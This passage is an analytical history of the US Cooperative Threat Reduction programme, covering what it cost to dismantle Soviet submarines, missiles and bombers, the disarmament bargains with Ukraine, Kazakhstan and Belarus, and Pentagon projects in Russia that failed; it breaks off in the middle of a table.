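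Local firms dismantled 20 Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base, on the Volga, between 1994 and 1997, with cutting equipment that the United States supplied. Supplying only equipment failed for submarines, but it was adequate for bombers because they have no toxic propellant tanks or reactors and can be dismantled with little more than saws, a crane and a crew.

### Missile submarines

In July 1991 the Soviet navy had 248 nuclear submarines, of which 62 carried ballistic missiles. By late 1993 the Russian navy had retired 90 nuclear submarines of all types. It ordered another 60 out of service in 1996 and 30 more in 1999. Most of them stayed in harbour, often with nuclear fuel still in their reactors, because the shipyards had neither the equipment nor the money to take them apart.

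The Russian government had assumed that the work would pay for itself. Engineers calculated that a Delta I, one of the older missile submarines, would yield 2,300 tons of scrap, including stainless steel, titanium alloy and copper, and that a Yankee would yield 3,600 tons. In 1992 former naval officers helped set up a company, Ekon, which received the first dismantling contracts. Under the engineers' plan, a yard would work through a submarine in this order:

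1. lift out the ballistic missiles;
2. remove the spent fuel from the reactors;
3. cut out the missile launch tubes;
4. decontaminate the boat and strip out reusable equipment;
5. cut out the reactor compartment and take it to a secure place;
6. cut up the rest of the hull and press the metal into one-metre cubes for sale.

Harahan gives an estimate of 32,000 working hours for dismantling a Delta I submarine. That can only cover part of the job, because the Zvezdochka shipyard on the White Sea later had 1,000 people dismantling submarines, and they would have worked that many hours in four days.

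From 1994 to 1996 the United States delivered magnetic cranes, excavators, cable choppers and guillotine balers, which slice and pack metal, to three shipyards: Zvezdochka, Nerpa in the Arctic and Zvezda near Vladivostok. But by October 1996, when Secretary of Defense William Perry visited Zvezdochka, the yards had worked on four missile submarines over three years without finishing any. They had eliminated 64 launch tubes and had 492 left to eliminate by the treaty deadline of December 2001. The yards' workers were going without pay, as were many in the fleet. In 1994 the Northern Fleet received less than 35 percent of the budget it had requested.

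Perry told his managers to find a better way of working with the yards. The Americans usually hired an integrating contractor, but the yard directors wanted to run the work themselves because they were trying to turn their yards into businesses. This also suited the Pentagon, since an American intermediary would have added about $2 million per submarine, and a permanent American presence would have been awkward at yards building new warships for the Russian navy. After 18 months of talks, the Pentagon began signing fixed-price contracts directly with the yards, starting with Zvezdochka in March 1998.

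The shipyards had planned to dismantle one submarine every 16 to 18 months, but under the American contracts they dismantled one every six to nine months. By 2001 the Pentagon had contracted for 20 submarines, one of them at a fourth yard, Sevmash, which handled the huge Typhoon class. The contracts gave paid work to a thousand people at Zvezdochka, about 600 at Nerpa and 800 to 1,000 in the Far East.

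The United States refurbished three Russian defuelling sites for the missiles removed from submarines. Together, the sites could handle about 100 missiles a year. Workers drained and neutralised each missile, left it in the open for 90 days so that American satellites could see it, then shredded the shell and baled the metal. They had destroyed 30 missiles by mid-1999 and a total of 238 by December 2001.

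As yards cut up submarines faster, Russia ran short of capacity to handle their spent fuel. Most of these submarines had two reactors. Naval service ships removed the spent fuel, which then had to stay in temporary storage for three years before a train took it to the Mayak plant in the Urals. Russia had only 18 of the special rail containers. One American manager, Ron Alberto, called spent fuel the "nemesis" of the whole submarine programme. The United States had wanted to pay for removing launch tubes, and Congress had limited the aid to missiles and their launchers. But a yard could not safely cut up a submarine with fuel on board, so the programme also paid for new onshore defuelling facilities at two yards and hired Mayak to reprocess the fuel from up to 15 submarines. For the remaining fuel, it ordered 44-ton concrete casks that could be used for both storage and rail transport.

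The yards had also been discharging radioactive wash water into the sea. Zvezdochka got a treatment plant under a $16 million contract, and it opened in October 2000. Japan supplied a $29 million floating plant for the Far East, and Norway paid for four more railcars for spent fuel. Both countries share seas with the Russian fleets, and they also worked on the many retired submarines that had never carried ballistic missiles, which the American programme could not cover.

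### What one submarine cost

Harahan gives the prices of the first four contracts:

| Shipyard | Signed | Submarines | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvezdochka | March 1998 | 1 Delta, already partly dismantled | $4,254,241 |
| Nerpa | May 1998 | 2 Deltas | $12,157,501 |
| Zvezdochka | June 1998 | 2 Deltas | $12,594,081 |
| Zvezda | January 1999 | 1 Delta, 1 Yankee | $11,489,630 |

Not counting the first submarine, whose missiles and launch tubes had already been removed, the yards charged $36.2 million to dismantle six submarines, or about $6 million each. These classes had 12 or 16 launch tubes per submarine, so the United States paid roughly $380,000 to $500,000 for each launcher removed from the treaty count.

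The contract price does not cover everything the United States paid for. In 2001 the programme expected to spend $86.3 million over five years on spent fuel, or about $2.1 million for each of the 41 submarines then planned. It expected to spend another $40 million on defuelling submarine missiles. The Russian navy had listed 597 with liquid fuel, so that is $67,000 per missile, or about $1 million for a submarine with 16 of them. Adding both amounts to the contract price gives a little over $9 million per submarine. The programme's own forecast at the time was $385 million for 41 submarines and their 612 missiles, or $9.4 million per submarine. Harahan does not itemise the forecast, so the close match may be partly luck.

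Even the $9 million figure leaves out many costs. It excludes Russia's costs for retiring the crews, removing the warheads, guarding the hulls and looking after the reactor compartments for decades to come. The American figure also excludes the cost of the officials who negotiated the contracts and flew out to check each stage.

The yards kept the scrap. In 2006 Zvezdochka and Sevmash sold 4,600 tons for about $800,000, while Zvezda got $2.4 million for 5,652 tons. At those prices the metal in a Delta I was worth between $400,000 and $1 million, at most a sixth of the contract price. Russia's original plan to finance the work from scrap was therefore unrealistic, unless the yards could have done the job for a small fraction of what they charged the Americans. Under Russian law the yards could spend the proceeds only on dismantling more nuclear submarines. They used the money for wages, for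 towing reactor sections and for handling fuel that the American contracts did not cover.

Dismantling a submarine for $6 million probably cost less than keeping it in service for a few more years, though the evidence is indirect. In September 1995 a power company cut off electricity to the naval base at Gadzhiyevo over $4.5 million in unpaid bills, about three-quarters of the price of dismantling one submarine. A submarine in service also needs a trained crew, regular refits, and maintenance for its missiles and reactors.

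But most of the early candidates for dismantling were not going back to sea. Even before START I, the Soviet navy had planned to scrap its 29 older missile submarines, because their service lives would end by 1999. The alternative was to leave them tied up in harbour, which was dangerous but cost little in any one year, so the navy kept putting the work off. Demolition therefore saved the Russian treasury much less than the cost of running an active submarine.

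*The Russian Strategic Forces* estimates that most of Russia's remaining strategic systems could have served for at least several years after 2008. The land-based SS-25 in particular was modern and reliable, though it needed more soldiers and more maintenance than a missile in a silo. Retiring an SS-25 regiment therefore saved Russia running costs, but it also meant giving up a working weapon. Russia gave up less by retiring the SS-24, because its guidance system had a design life of only 11 years and its spare parts came from factories in Ukraine.

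### The budget after 2002

The Congressional Research Service puts total American funding for strategic offensive arms elimination in Russia at $1,463 million for fiscal 1993 to 2008, an average of about $91 million a year. The money came unevenly:

| Fiscal year | Funding for Russia, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 133.4 |
| 2003 | 70.1 |
| 2004 | 57.6 |
| 2006 | 49.7 |
| 2007 | 78.9 |
| 2008 | 92.9 |

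The 57 percent fall in funding between 2002 and 2004 had two causes unrelated to how much work remained. The certification dispute of 2002 left the Pentagon with unspent money, so it asked for less in 2004. And after the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration put more money into countering chemical and biological weapons, which it thought terrorists might obtain. Funding for a single chemical weapons destruction plant in Russia rose from $50 million in fiscal 2002 to $200.3 million in fiscal 2004. In 2006 Congress approved $78.9 million for destroying missiles and submarines, but the administration then moved much of it elsewhere, mainly to securing warhead storage sites.

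Russia was by then paying for more of the work. Shumkov, who had managed the eliminations from the Russian side, estimated that the United States had covered about 80 percent of the cost of dismantling submarines, missiles and bombers in the 1990s and almost half under Bush and Putin. The 80 percent figure seems too high for the first half of the 1990s, when Russia was financing the work and the Americans were mostly sending tools. It fits the years after 1997 much better.

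### How to read the final scorecard

The programme kept a running tally of its results, which it called the scorecard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the last update, of 31 May 2013:

| Category | Held around 1994 | Result by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
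| ICBMs destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| ICBM silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine missile launchers eliminated | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Submarine-launched missiles destroyed | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
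| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| Warhead train shipments | – | 616 | 829 |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | – | 24 | 24 |
| Biological laboratories secured | – | 47 | 82 |

The scorecard covers every country that received help, not just Russia. It includes the silos and bombers in Ukraine and the test tunnels in Kazakhstan. About 3,300 of the deactivated warheads came from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

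The scorecard's first line, 7,616 warheads deactivated, is the easiest to misunderstand. A warhead counts as deactivated once a crew has taken it off its missile, whether Russia later dismantled it, stored it or kept it for another missile. Removing these warheads from the weapons that had carried them in the early 1990s improved safety, but the Russian stockpile did not necessarily shrink by that number.

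The "more than 2,500" missiles that Nunn and Lugar cited in 2014 were 926 ICBMs, 695 submarine-launched missiles and 906 air-to-surface missiles. More than a third were thus air-to-surface missiles carried by bombers, which are far smaller than an SS-18 and much easier to destroy.

The programme measured its success against the targets in the last column, which were agreed with the recipients and often well below the original holdings. For bombers, it reached 100 percent by eliminating 155 of the original 233. The amount of American help also varied between units on the scorecard. A Tu-95 that Russian workers sawed up with donated tools presumably counts the same as one that an American contractor dismantled entirely.

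Among the delivery systems, the mobile launcher was furthest from its target, at 55 percent. Russia was retiring these SS-25 trucks only as the replacement arrived. The rest of the work was slowing down as well. The programme recorded the destruction of 61 ICBMs and 11 silos in Russia in fiscal 2008, but only one ICBM and no silos in fiscal 2011. When American officials asked about the pace at their twice-yearly meetings in Moscow, the Russian officials told them to ask the government's leaders.

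## What Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were offered for giving up inherited weapons

The United States and Russia wanted Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up every nuclear weapon on their soil, and Ukraine's parliament had not agreed to this when the first American offers arrived. The aid was therefore part of what Ukraine was offered in return for disarming. Russia stayed a nuclear power and had already decided to retire most of the weapons that American money helped it scrap, so the money there mainly affected how fast shipyards and demolition crews could work. Aid for carrying out a decision works if the silos are dismantled, but aid offered in return for disarming works only if it changes what a government or parliament is willing to do, which can happen before any money is spent.

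### Ukraine's claim

*The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history of the negotiations by a former American ambassador to Kyiv, lists 176 ICBMs, 44 heavy bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine at independence. Ukraine had declared in July 1990 that it would have no nuclear weapons, largely because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but some nationalists in the Ukrainian parliament wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent against Russia.

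Shortly after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials working out what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine would need its own system for controlling and launching the missiles, a way to dispose of old warheads, and tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. It had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure the warheads would work, and many of them would reach the end of their service life by the late 1990s. The force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government accepted that it had to give up the weapons but never mentioned the review in public. Pifer suggests that publishing it could have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

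Ukraine then negotiated over who would protect it afterwards, who would pay to destroy the missiles and silos, and how and where they would be destroyed. It also wanted payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which can be diluted into fuel for power reactors. Russia insisted that the warheads were Russian but was willing to treat the missiles, bombers and silos as Ukrainian, which left Ukraine to pay for eliminating them. American officials avoided the question of who owned the warheads, but they held that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium. When the United States agreed in February 1993 to buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads, it told Russia that Ukraine had to receive fair compensation.

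By May 1992 Russia had removed some 2,500 tactical warheads from Ukraine without paying for them. Ukrainian negotiators now wanted payment for those too.

### The first American offers

By the end of 1992 President Bush had told Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, that the United States would help pay for disarmament. At first Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had to approve START I and the Non-Proliferation Treaty before any aid could begin. In June 1993 the Clinton administration relaxed this condition so that aid could begin once Ukraine started taking warheads off its missiles. The following month the two countries' defence ministers signed a memorandum pledging $175 million.

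Ukraine's foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, estimated that the projects his government wanted, including officers' flats and cleaning up the missile bases, would cost more than $2.5 billion. The American negotiator, James Goodby, dismissed the figure and reminded the Ukrainians of the $175 million, according to Harahan.

Ukraine was in a poor position to hold out. Prices rose by at least 50 percent a month in the second half of 1993, and the country owed Russia a great deal for natural gas. The Russian gas company Gazprom cut deliveries by a quarter a week before Kravchuk met Boris Yeltsin at Massandra, in Crimea, that September. The presidents agreed that Ukraine would hand over all its warheads within two years of ratification and receive reactor fuel in return. The deal collapsed almost at once, amid complaints in Kyiv that Kravchuk had given up too much for too little.

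In November the Rada ratified START I with conditions. Its resolution obliged Ukraine to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads, and made elimination depend on security guarantees and financial assistance. The Rada also demanded compensation for the tactical warheads. The United States found these terms unacceptable, but the negotiators at least learned what the parliament wanted.

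### The Trilateral Statement

Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Together with private letters and later agreements, it gave Ukraine four things:

| Ukraine received | From | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, for the uranium in strategic warheads | Russia | 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and more as the remaining warheads left |
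| Debt relief, for the uranium in tactical warheads | Russia | $400–520 million, settled in February 1994 |
| Help with dismantling | United States | At least $175 million |
| Security assurances | United States, Russia, Britain | Signed at Budapest on 5 December 1994 |

In return, Ukraine had ten months to send Russia at least 200 warheads and to remove the warheads from all 46 of its SS-24s, its most modern missiles. It was to send the rest of its warheads "in the shortest possible time".

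Harahan gives a much higher figure for the debt relief, up to $2.5 billion. Pifer links that figure to the failed Massandra deal, in which Russia would have written off $2.5 billion of debt in return for Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet. The lower figure is therefore more likely to be the relief Ukraine was offered for the warheads.

Russia's atomic energy ministry didn't have the cash to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The Americans would deduct this from what they owed Russia for weapons uranium.

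The three presidents kept two of the commitments secret by putting them in private letters. Ukraine agreed to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996, but Kravchuk could not admit such an early date to the Rada. Russia agreed to pay for the tactical warheads, but feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

Kravchuk still had second thoughts. Clinton stopped in Kyiv two days before the signing and warned him that backing out would badly damage Ukraine's relations with the United States. Kravchuk then agreed to sign.

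### Warheads for fuel

Russian and Ukrainian officials drew up monthly schedules for exchanging warheads and fuel. Russia received the first 60 warheads in March 1994. Ukraine complained that the fuel was slow to come, and in April it reported the first deliveries. If one side fell behind, the other could hold back its next shipment. This nearly happened in May 1996, when a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the last warhead trains. The two governments settled the dispute, and the trains left on 31 May, a day before the secret deadline.

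The 43rd Rocket Army sent 675 warheads in 1994, 477 in 1995 and 174 in 1996, and the bomber force sent more than 400. Ukraine got 40 to 50 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and Volodymyr Horbulin, the Ukrainian president's national security adviser, told Harahan that the country would have had serious energy problems without the fuel.

The American money came much later than the Russian fuel. In September 1994 Valeriy Shmarov, Ukraine's defence minister, complained that the aid "practically has not started" and that Ukraine was paying for almost all the dismantling itself. He valued the equipment received so far at $4 million to $5 million, and the Pentagon's figure was about $4 million. Yet by the end of that year Ukraine had handed over half of its missile warheads in return for Russian fuel and American promises.

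In March 1994 William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense, raised the sum for eliminating strategic arms in Ukraine from $135 million to $185 million and promised up to $40 million more for converting arms factories. The United States had committed $297 million by April 1995 and, according to Woolf's accounts, nearly four times the original $175 million by January 2002.

### Homes, silos and bombers

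The 43rd Rocket Army could not legally close its bases until its retiring officers had homes. It had about 6,000 officers and warrant officers in March 1994, and the government said it could house only 3,500. Perry committed $20 million to the problem. An American builder, Bill Harbert International, received a $10 million contract for 300 prefabricated houses at Pervomaysk, about $33,000 each, and built them with a local firm that used to make parts for Soviet warships. A second contract, for $16 million, paid for 195 flats at Khmelnytskyi, about $82,000 each. Together the contracts provided 495 homes for the 2,500 families who needed them, and the congressional ban on housing ruled out more.

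Demolition continued for years after the last warhead left Ukraine. Ukrainian crews lifted the last of 130 SS-19 missiles from its silo in June 1998. The United States paid for a $27 million plant at Dnipropetrovsk to clean toxic fuel residue out of the missiles and cut them up, because all such Soviet plants were in Russia. In 1994, Ukraine had put off deciding what to do with the empty SS-24s because, Harahan writes, it first wanted to see whether Russia and the United States would keep their commitments. Its last SS-24 silo was destroyed in October 2001, about six weeks before the START I deadline.

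Towards the end of the 1990s, Russia bought some of Ukraine's SS-19s and heavy bombers, usually by writing down Ukrainian debt. Ukraine could therefore choose between selling its bombers to Russia and having the United States pay to cut them up. Ukraine could count the weapons it sold as eliminated because they had left its territory, but Russia gained working missiles and aircraft.

### Kazakhstan

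Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s in silos and about 40 bombers. President Nursultan Nazarbayev followed Ukraine's position for a few months in early 1992, but by May he had returned to his original preference for giving up the weapons. Kazakhstan needed Western technology to develop its oil and could not maintain a nuclear force. Eliminating every silo in Kazakhstan accounted for two-thirds of the cut in SS-18s that START I required. All the bombers had flown to Russia by the end of 1994. The aid paid for destroying silos and for sealing the tunnels at the Soviet nuclear test site, although START I did not require the tunnels to be closed.

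Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a warehouse at the Ulba metallurgical plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk. The Soviet Union had made it as fuel for Alfa-class submarines. It was about 90 percent uranium-235, and there was enough for some two dozen bombs. The plant had poor records and weak security. Russian officials said they didn't want the uranium, so the United States decided to buy it and fly it out in secret, in an operation called Project Sapphire, so that no other government could get it first.

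Clinton approved the airlift on 7 October 1994. A team of 31 Americans worked 12-hour days at the plant from 14 October to 11 November, repacking the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping containers. Trucks took them to the airport, and three C-5 transport planes flew them to Delaware in about 20 hours. The administration announced the operation on 23 November. Vladimir Shkolnik, who headed Kazakhstan's nuclear energy agency, valued the compensation, including medical equipment, computers and vehicles, at $30 million. That comes to about $50,000 per kilogram.

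This was the simplest bargain in the programme. Kazakhstan sold material it could not use, and the United States took it away within weeks, so nobody had to inspect a site for years afterwards or worry that Kazakhstan might change its mind.

### Belarus

Belarus asked for the least. Its 81 SS-25 missiles were carried on trucks, so Russia could remove them without demolishing any silos. Its parliament voted quickly to return them, and Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993. After Alexander Lukashenko became president in 1994, his government hinted that it might keep the missiles, but Pifer writes that nobody in Russia or the West took this seriously. By the end of that year 45 of the 81 had gone to Russia, and the rest soon followed.

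Belarus was among the first countries to qualify for aid, but it lost its certification for fiscal 1998 and became ineligible for new funding.

### What the payments bought

The country that held out longest received the most American money for each missile or bomber on its soil:

| | Missiles and bombers in 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | US aid announced by January 2002 | Aid per missile or bomber |
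|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 220 | December 1994 | $661.7 million | $3.0 million |
| Kazakhstan | 144 | February 1994 | $163.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Belarus | 81 | 1993 | $70.0 million | $0.9 million |

Bargaining explains only part of the gap in aid between Ukraine and Belarus. Ukraine had more silos to demolish and dismantled most of its missiles at home, while Belarus could send its missiles away by rail or road. The aid also covered other work, such as export controls. Still, the United States first offered Ukraine $175 million, Ukrainian officials pressed for increases throughout, and Ukraine ended up with far more.

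Whether the money changed the outcome is less clear. The Ukrainian government had decided against keeping the weapons before anyone offered to pay, and it feared isolation from the West if it delayed much longer. In December 1993 the party of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, a Russian nationalist, did well in Russia's elections, which made good relations with the United States more urgent for Ukraine. According to Pifer, money played a supporting role by making agreement easier when the negotiations might have stalled.

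The payments probably affected the timing most. START I would have let Ukraine keep some weapons for seven years after the treaty entered into force, but its warheads were gone in eighteen months. The Rada dropped its conditions and ratified START I again on 3 February 1994, by 260 votes to 3, less than three weeks after the Trilateral Statement offered something on each of its main demands. Russia had refused to bring the treaty into force until all three countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the American and Russian reductions also depended on Ukraine. A few hundred million dollars was a small price for removing that obstacle, even if the money was only one of several reasons Ukraine agreed.

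The security assurances, by contrast, committed the United States to almost nothing new. In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They had already made these promises elsewhere, mainly in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. James Baker, Bush's Secretary of State, had accepted the idea only because it created no new obligations. American lawyers kept the text from being legally binding. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the American delegation had stated for the record at the January talks that it meant "assurance", the weaker term.

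### Did Ukraine sell too cheaply?

Some Ukrainians objected to the deal from the start. *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*, a Deseret News report from January 1994, quotes the opposition leader Ivan Zayetz as saying that President Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered" to American and Russian pressure. This remained a minority complaint for twenty years. *Getting Rid of Nukes*, a Brookings paper written for the Trilateral Statement's twentieth anniversary, notes that Ukraine had never invoked the Budapest Memorandum, even when Russia imposed trade sanctions on it in 2013.

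Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Many Ukrainians and some of their Western supporters now regard the bargain as a terrible mistake because, in their view, Ukraine gave up the one thing that might have deterred Russia in return for a worthless promise. Marking the memorandum's 31st anniversary, Polskie Radio (2025) described the deal as an exchange of the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal for "security guarantees", which the United States had taken great care not to give.

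The usual reply is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to trade away. According to both governments, a launch needed orders from both Moscow and Kyiv, and the Russians had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. The arsenal was also wearing out. In the spring of 1993 one depot held 240 warheads, about five times its normal capacity, and that June the 43rd Rocket Army took two regiments off alert because parts in their warheads had expired. Russia had an interest in exaggerating these dangers, but the rocket army's commander, Vladimir Mikhtyuk, reported them too. When the defence minister demanded an oath of allegiance to Ukraine in January 1994, about 900 of the rocket army's officers, some 40 percent, chose to serve in Russia instead.

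This reply is strong for 1994 but weaker over a longer period. Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads in storage, and American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain control of the launch system. Ukraine's factories had built the SS-24 missile. With enough time and money, Ukraine could perhaps have made a small force work. But it would have had to do so during hyperinflation, while Russia controlled its gas supply and the United States threatened to isolate it. An attempt might have caused the crisis with Russia that the weapons were supposed to prevent.

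Asking for more money, as some critics say Ukraine should have done, would not have stopped Russia's invasion twenty years later. Harahan cites an estimate of $1 billion for the nuclear material in the warheads. Debt relief and American aid bring the whole package to about $2 billion, less than Ukraine had wanted for dismantling alone. Ukraine could trade warheads for fuel one shipment at a time and stop if Russia cheated, but by the time Russia broke its security assurances, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Only a binding commitment to defend Ukraine would have addressed that. The Ukrainian negotiator Borys Tarasyuk had proposed a treaty on security guarantees in Washington in July 1993, and the Americans turned him down. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to take such a treaty to the Senate.

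## Unused plants, disputes over access and liability, and Russia's exit

The United States lost leverage whenever it paid for a building in Russia before Russia had committed to using it, much as Ukraine did when it handed over its warheads. By early 2003 the Pentagon had spent $195 million on two rocket fuel disposal projects that never disposed of any fuel. It was also finishing a nuclear material storage facility that Russia planned to leave three-quarters empty, and it had bought fences for warhead depots that Pentagon staff could not enter.

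### The fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

By the mid-1990s the Russian defence ministry had run out of places to store the fuel from its old missiles. Russia had asked the United States to help it dispose of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl fuel and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser. In a 1993 agreement the Pentagon offered eight transportable incinerators. The next year it instead proposed a plant that would turn the heptyl into a commercial product. In April 1995 it hired Thiokol, an American maker of rocket motors, to build the plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon later agreed to pay for equipment and infrastructure that Russia had promised to finance.

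Heptyl is also the fuel of the Proton, a large Russian space rocket that burns more than 170 tonnes of it per launch. In September 1993 the two governments signed an agreement that let Russia sell launches to foreign customers. Russia then stopped making new heptyl, and in 1996, as Proton launches increased, its officials decided to clean and use the old missile fuel. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) counts 102 launches of heptyl-fuelled rockets between 1995 and June 2002, which used about 12,500 tonnes of the fuel. The auditors thought engine tests could have doubled this figure, but a NASA official told them such tests don't always run as long as a real flight.

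The Pentagon first heard of this in January 2002, in an informal conversation with Russian space agency officials, six months before the plant was due to start work. The agency's project manager said he had found out only a few weeks earlier. The defence ministry owned the fuel and was selling it to the Proton's manufacturer, while its fuel directorate kept asking him when the plant would be ready. He put three-quarters of the blame for the silence on the ministry, but the auditors did not hear the ministry's side.

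The ministry seems to have wanted the plant as insurance. If the launch business had ended, the tanks would have filled again, and the plant cost Russia nothing while it sat idle.

In December 1992 Russian officials told the Pentagon that they would use some missile fuel for space launches, but they put the amount at only 3,000 tonnes. None of the project plans listed this use as a risk. Russia had no obligation to deliver any fuel to the plant and faced no penalty if it didn't. The Americans had no right to measure what was in the storage tanks, and Pentagon officials admitted that they had never asked for that right.

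American officials had the right to inspect the containers the United States had supplied for moving the fuel. Inspectors matched serial numbers against a list but relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside, because they lacked the equipment and training to check safely. These visits stopped in June 1999. The renewed umbrella agreement called for new inspection procedures, but the Pentagon did not arrange to discuss them until July 2002.

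By then it had spent $85.4 million on the heptyl plant and $10.1 million on systems for the oxidiser, which it cancelled at the design stage. Guarding and maintaining the idle plant cost another $197,000 a month. In February 2003 the Pentagon decided to take the plant apart for salvage. Officials had estimated that the most valuable components would fetch about $3 million.

The episode did little harm to arms control. The United States had wanted to keep full fuel tanks from delaying the destruction of missiles, and the space launches had emptied the tanks. But it lost money because it had treated the fuel as waste when Russia could sell it. The Inspector General recommended asking Russia to spend the proceeds on threat reduction, and in August 2002 the Pentagon at least obtained the right to audit them.

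### The motor plant that two regions refused

Russia did need the plant for burning solid rocket motors but could not find a place to put it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) describes a long series of warnings. In January 1997 the Pentagon's technical evaluators noted that nobody had yet used Lockheed Martin's closed burning process at production scale. They also thought the environmental permit could be very hard to get, which they called "a political rather than a technical issue". On 14 April a senior Russian defence official wrote that people in Perm, the chosen city, would block the plant and that the federal authorities probably couldn't overrule them. The Pentagon signed a $52.4 million contract with Lockheed Martin the same month.

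Perm rejected the plant in December 1997 after a local vote. Later that month, the Russian prime minister moved it to Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, and the Pentagon accepted the new site.

The contract covered the whole job, from design to testing, and had no points at which the Pentagon had to decide whether to go on. The money therefore kept flowing while the Russian authorities deliberated:

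| Period | Spent, millions of dollars | State of Russian approval |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 to May 1999 | 17.5 | Feasibility study under way |
| May 1999 to July 2001 | 55.0 | Russian officials reviewing the study |
| July 2001 to April 2003 | 27.2 | Study approved, no land |
| Total | 99.7 | |

More than half of the total thus went on design and site work during two years when Russia had approved nothing. Residents of Votkinsk were also protesting, and the Udmurt government postponed its decision on the land until after local elections in April 2002. In July the Russian space agency promised the land by the end of September, but in October it wrote that the Udmurt terms were unacceptable and suggested giving up. One of its managers proposed a third site, but the Americans were no longer willing to continue. Russia formally ended the project in January 2003, explaining that its regulations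 didn't allow it to allocate the land without local consent.

The Pentagon managed the project poorly. It could not show that anyone had asked Russia to provide the land. An earlier project manager had kept his records on a laptop, and the files were gone. The project plan did not list land as a risk until April 2002, five years after the contract. The Russians, for their part, complained that the Americans had taken so long over the design that the plant could not have opened before 2007, when all the work was originally meant to be finished by 2002.

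Under the "cash-on-delivery" arrangement, Russia burned the motors in the open air at Perm, the city that had rejected the closed plant. The Pentagon also expected to spend up to $44.9 million on temporary missile storage and on improving Russia's existing burning sites.

### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

The reforms of 2002 and 2003 aimed mainly to lose less money on future projects. The Pentagon already planned to approve each project in phases. Managers now also had to write down in advance the conditions for moving a project to its next phase or stopping it, and to send a warning when a project was likely to miss a target. Both governments signed plans listing what each had to provide.

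These rules had some effect. According to GAO, the Pentagon dropped a missile project in Ukraine in 2003, while it was still in development, because it considered the destruction method Ukraine preferred too risky. In 2004 the Pentagon stopped new construction at a chemical weapons plant in Russia for three months, until the Russian side dropped demands for an unnecessary redesign of the boiler house. GAO also reports that 24 of the 30 officials it interviewed thought the new system had improved their projects, though this is weaker evidence because they were describing their own work.

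Congress barred the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2004, from committing more than 40 percent of a construction project's cost before it had the permits needed to start building, unless the Secretary of Defense declared the project in the national interest. Every February the Secretary also had to certify that Russia remained committed to using each building as intended.

One of the Inspector General's main recommendations was to write remedies into the agreements for cases where Russia failed to use what it received. The Pentagon did not adopt it, and a senior official replied that this "may not be beneficial from a policy perspective". A fine would have been hard to collect from a government that was receiving aid because it was short of money, and cutting off the aid would have left more missiles standing. Paying after the work was done avoided this problem because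 Russia bore the loss if it did nothing. But that arrangement requires the recipient to fund the work first, which Russia could not afford to do in the mid-1990s.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003) warned that the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, near the Urals, could fail as the Votkinsk project had. The Pentagon had spent $203.9 million of an expected $887.3 million on the plant. Russian authorities had approved only 13 of the 38 design packages, and local people were angry about plans to bring in nerve agent from other depots. Managers argued that a poor region would not turn down the jobs, but the auditors pointed out that managers had said the same about Votkinsk. The managers were right about Shchuch'ye, and the plant opened in 2009.

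### Fences without access

The United States bought fencing for Russia's nuclear warhead depots but could not see whether it was installed. The 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian defence ministry that guards warheads, told the Pentagon that it needed 123 kilometres of fencing at 52 locations but would not say where they were. The Pentagon bought all the fencing and began delivering it in late 1997. The ministry had agreed to install it at its own expense, but by spring 2002 it reported having installed only 42 kilometres, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

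The Pentagon estimated that installing the donated equipment would cost about $1 million a kilometre, or roughly $123 million in total, which fell to a ministry that couldn't pay experienced contractors. The Pentagon refused to pay for the installation unless its staff could visit the sites. It had also spent $35 million testing alarms and entry controls at a training centre near Moscow but had not been able to install any at a depot.

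How much the Americans could see depended largely on which Russian organisation owned the site. GAO's figures show the differences. The fencing figure dates from spring 2002 and the others from January 2003:

| Type of site | Russian owner | American department | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
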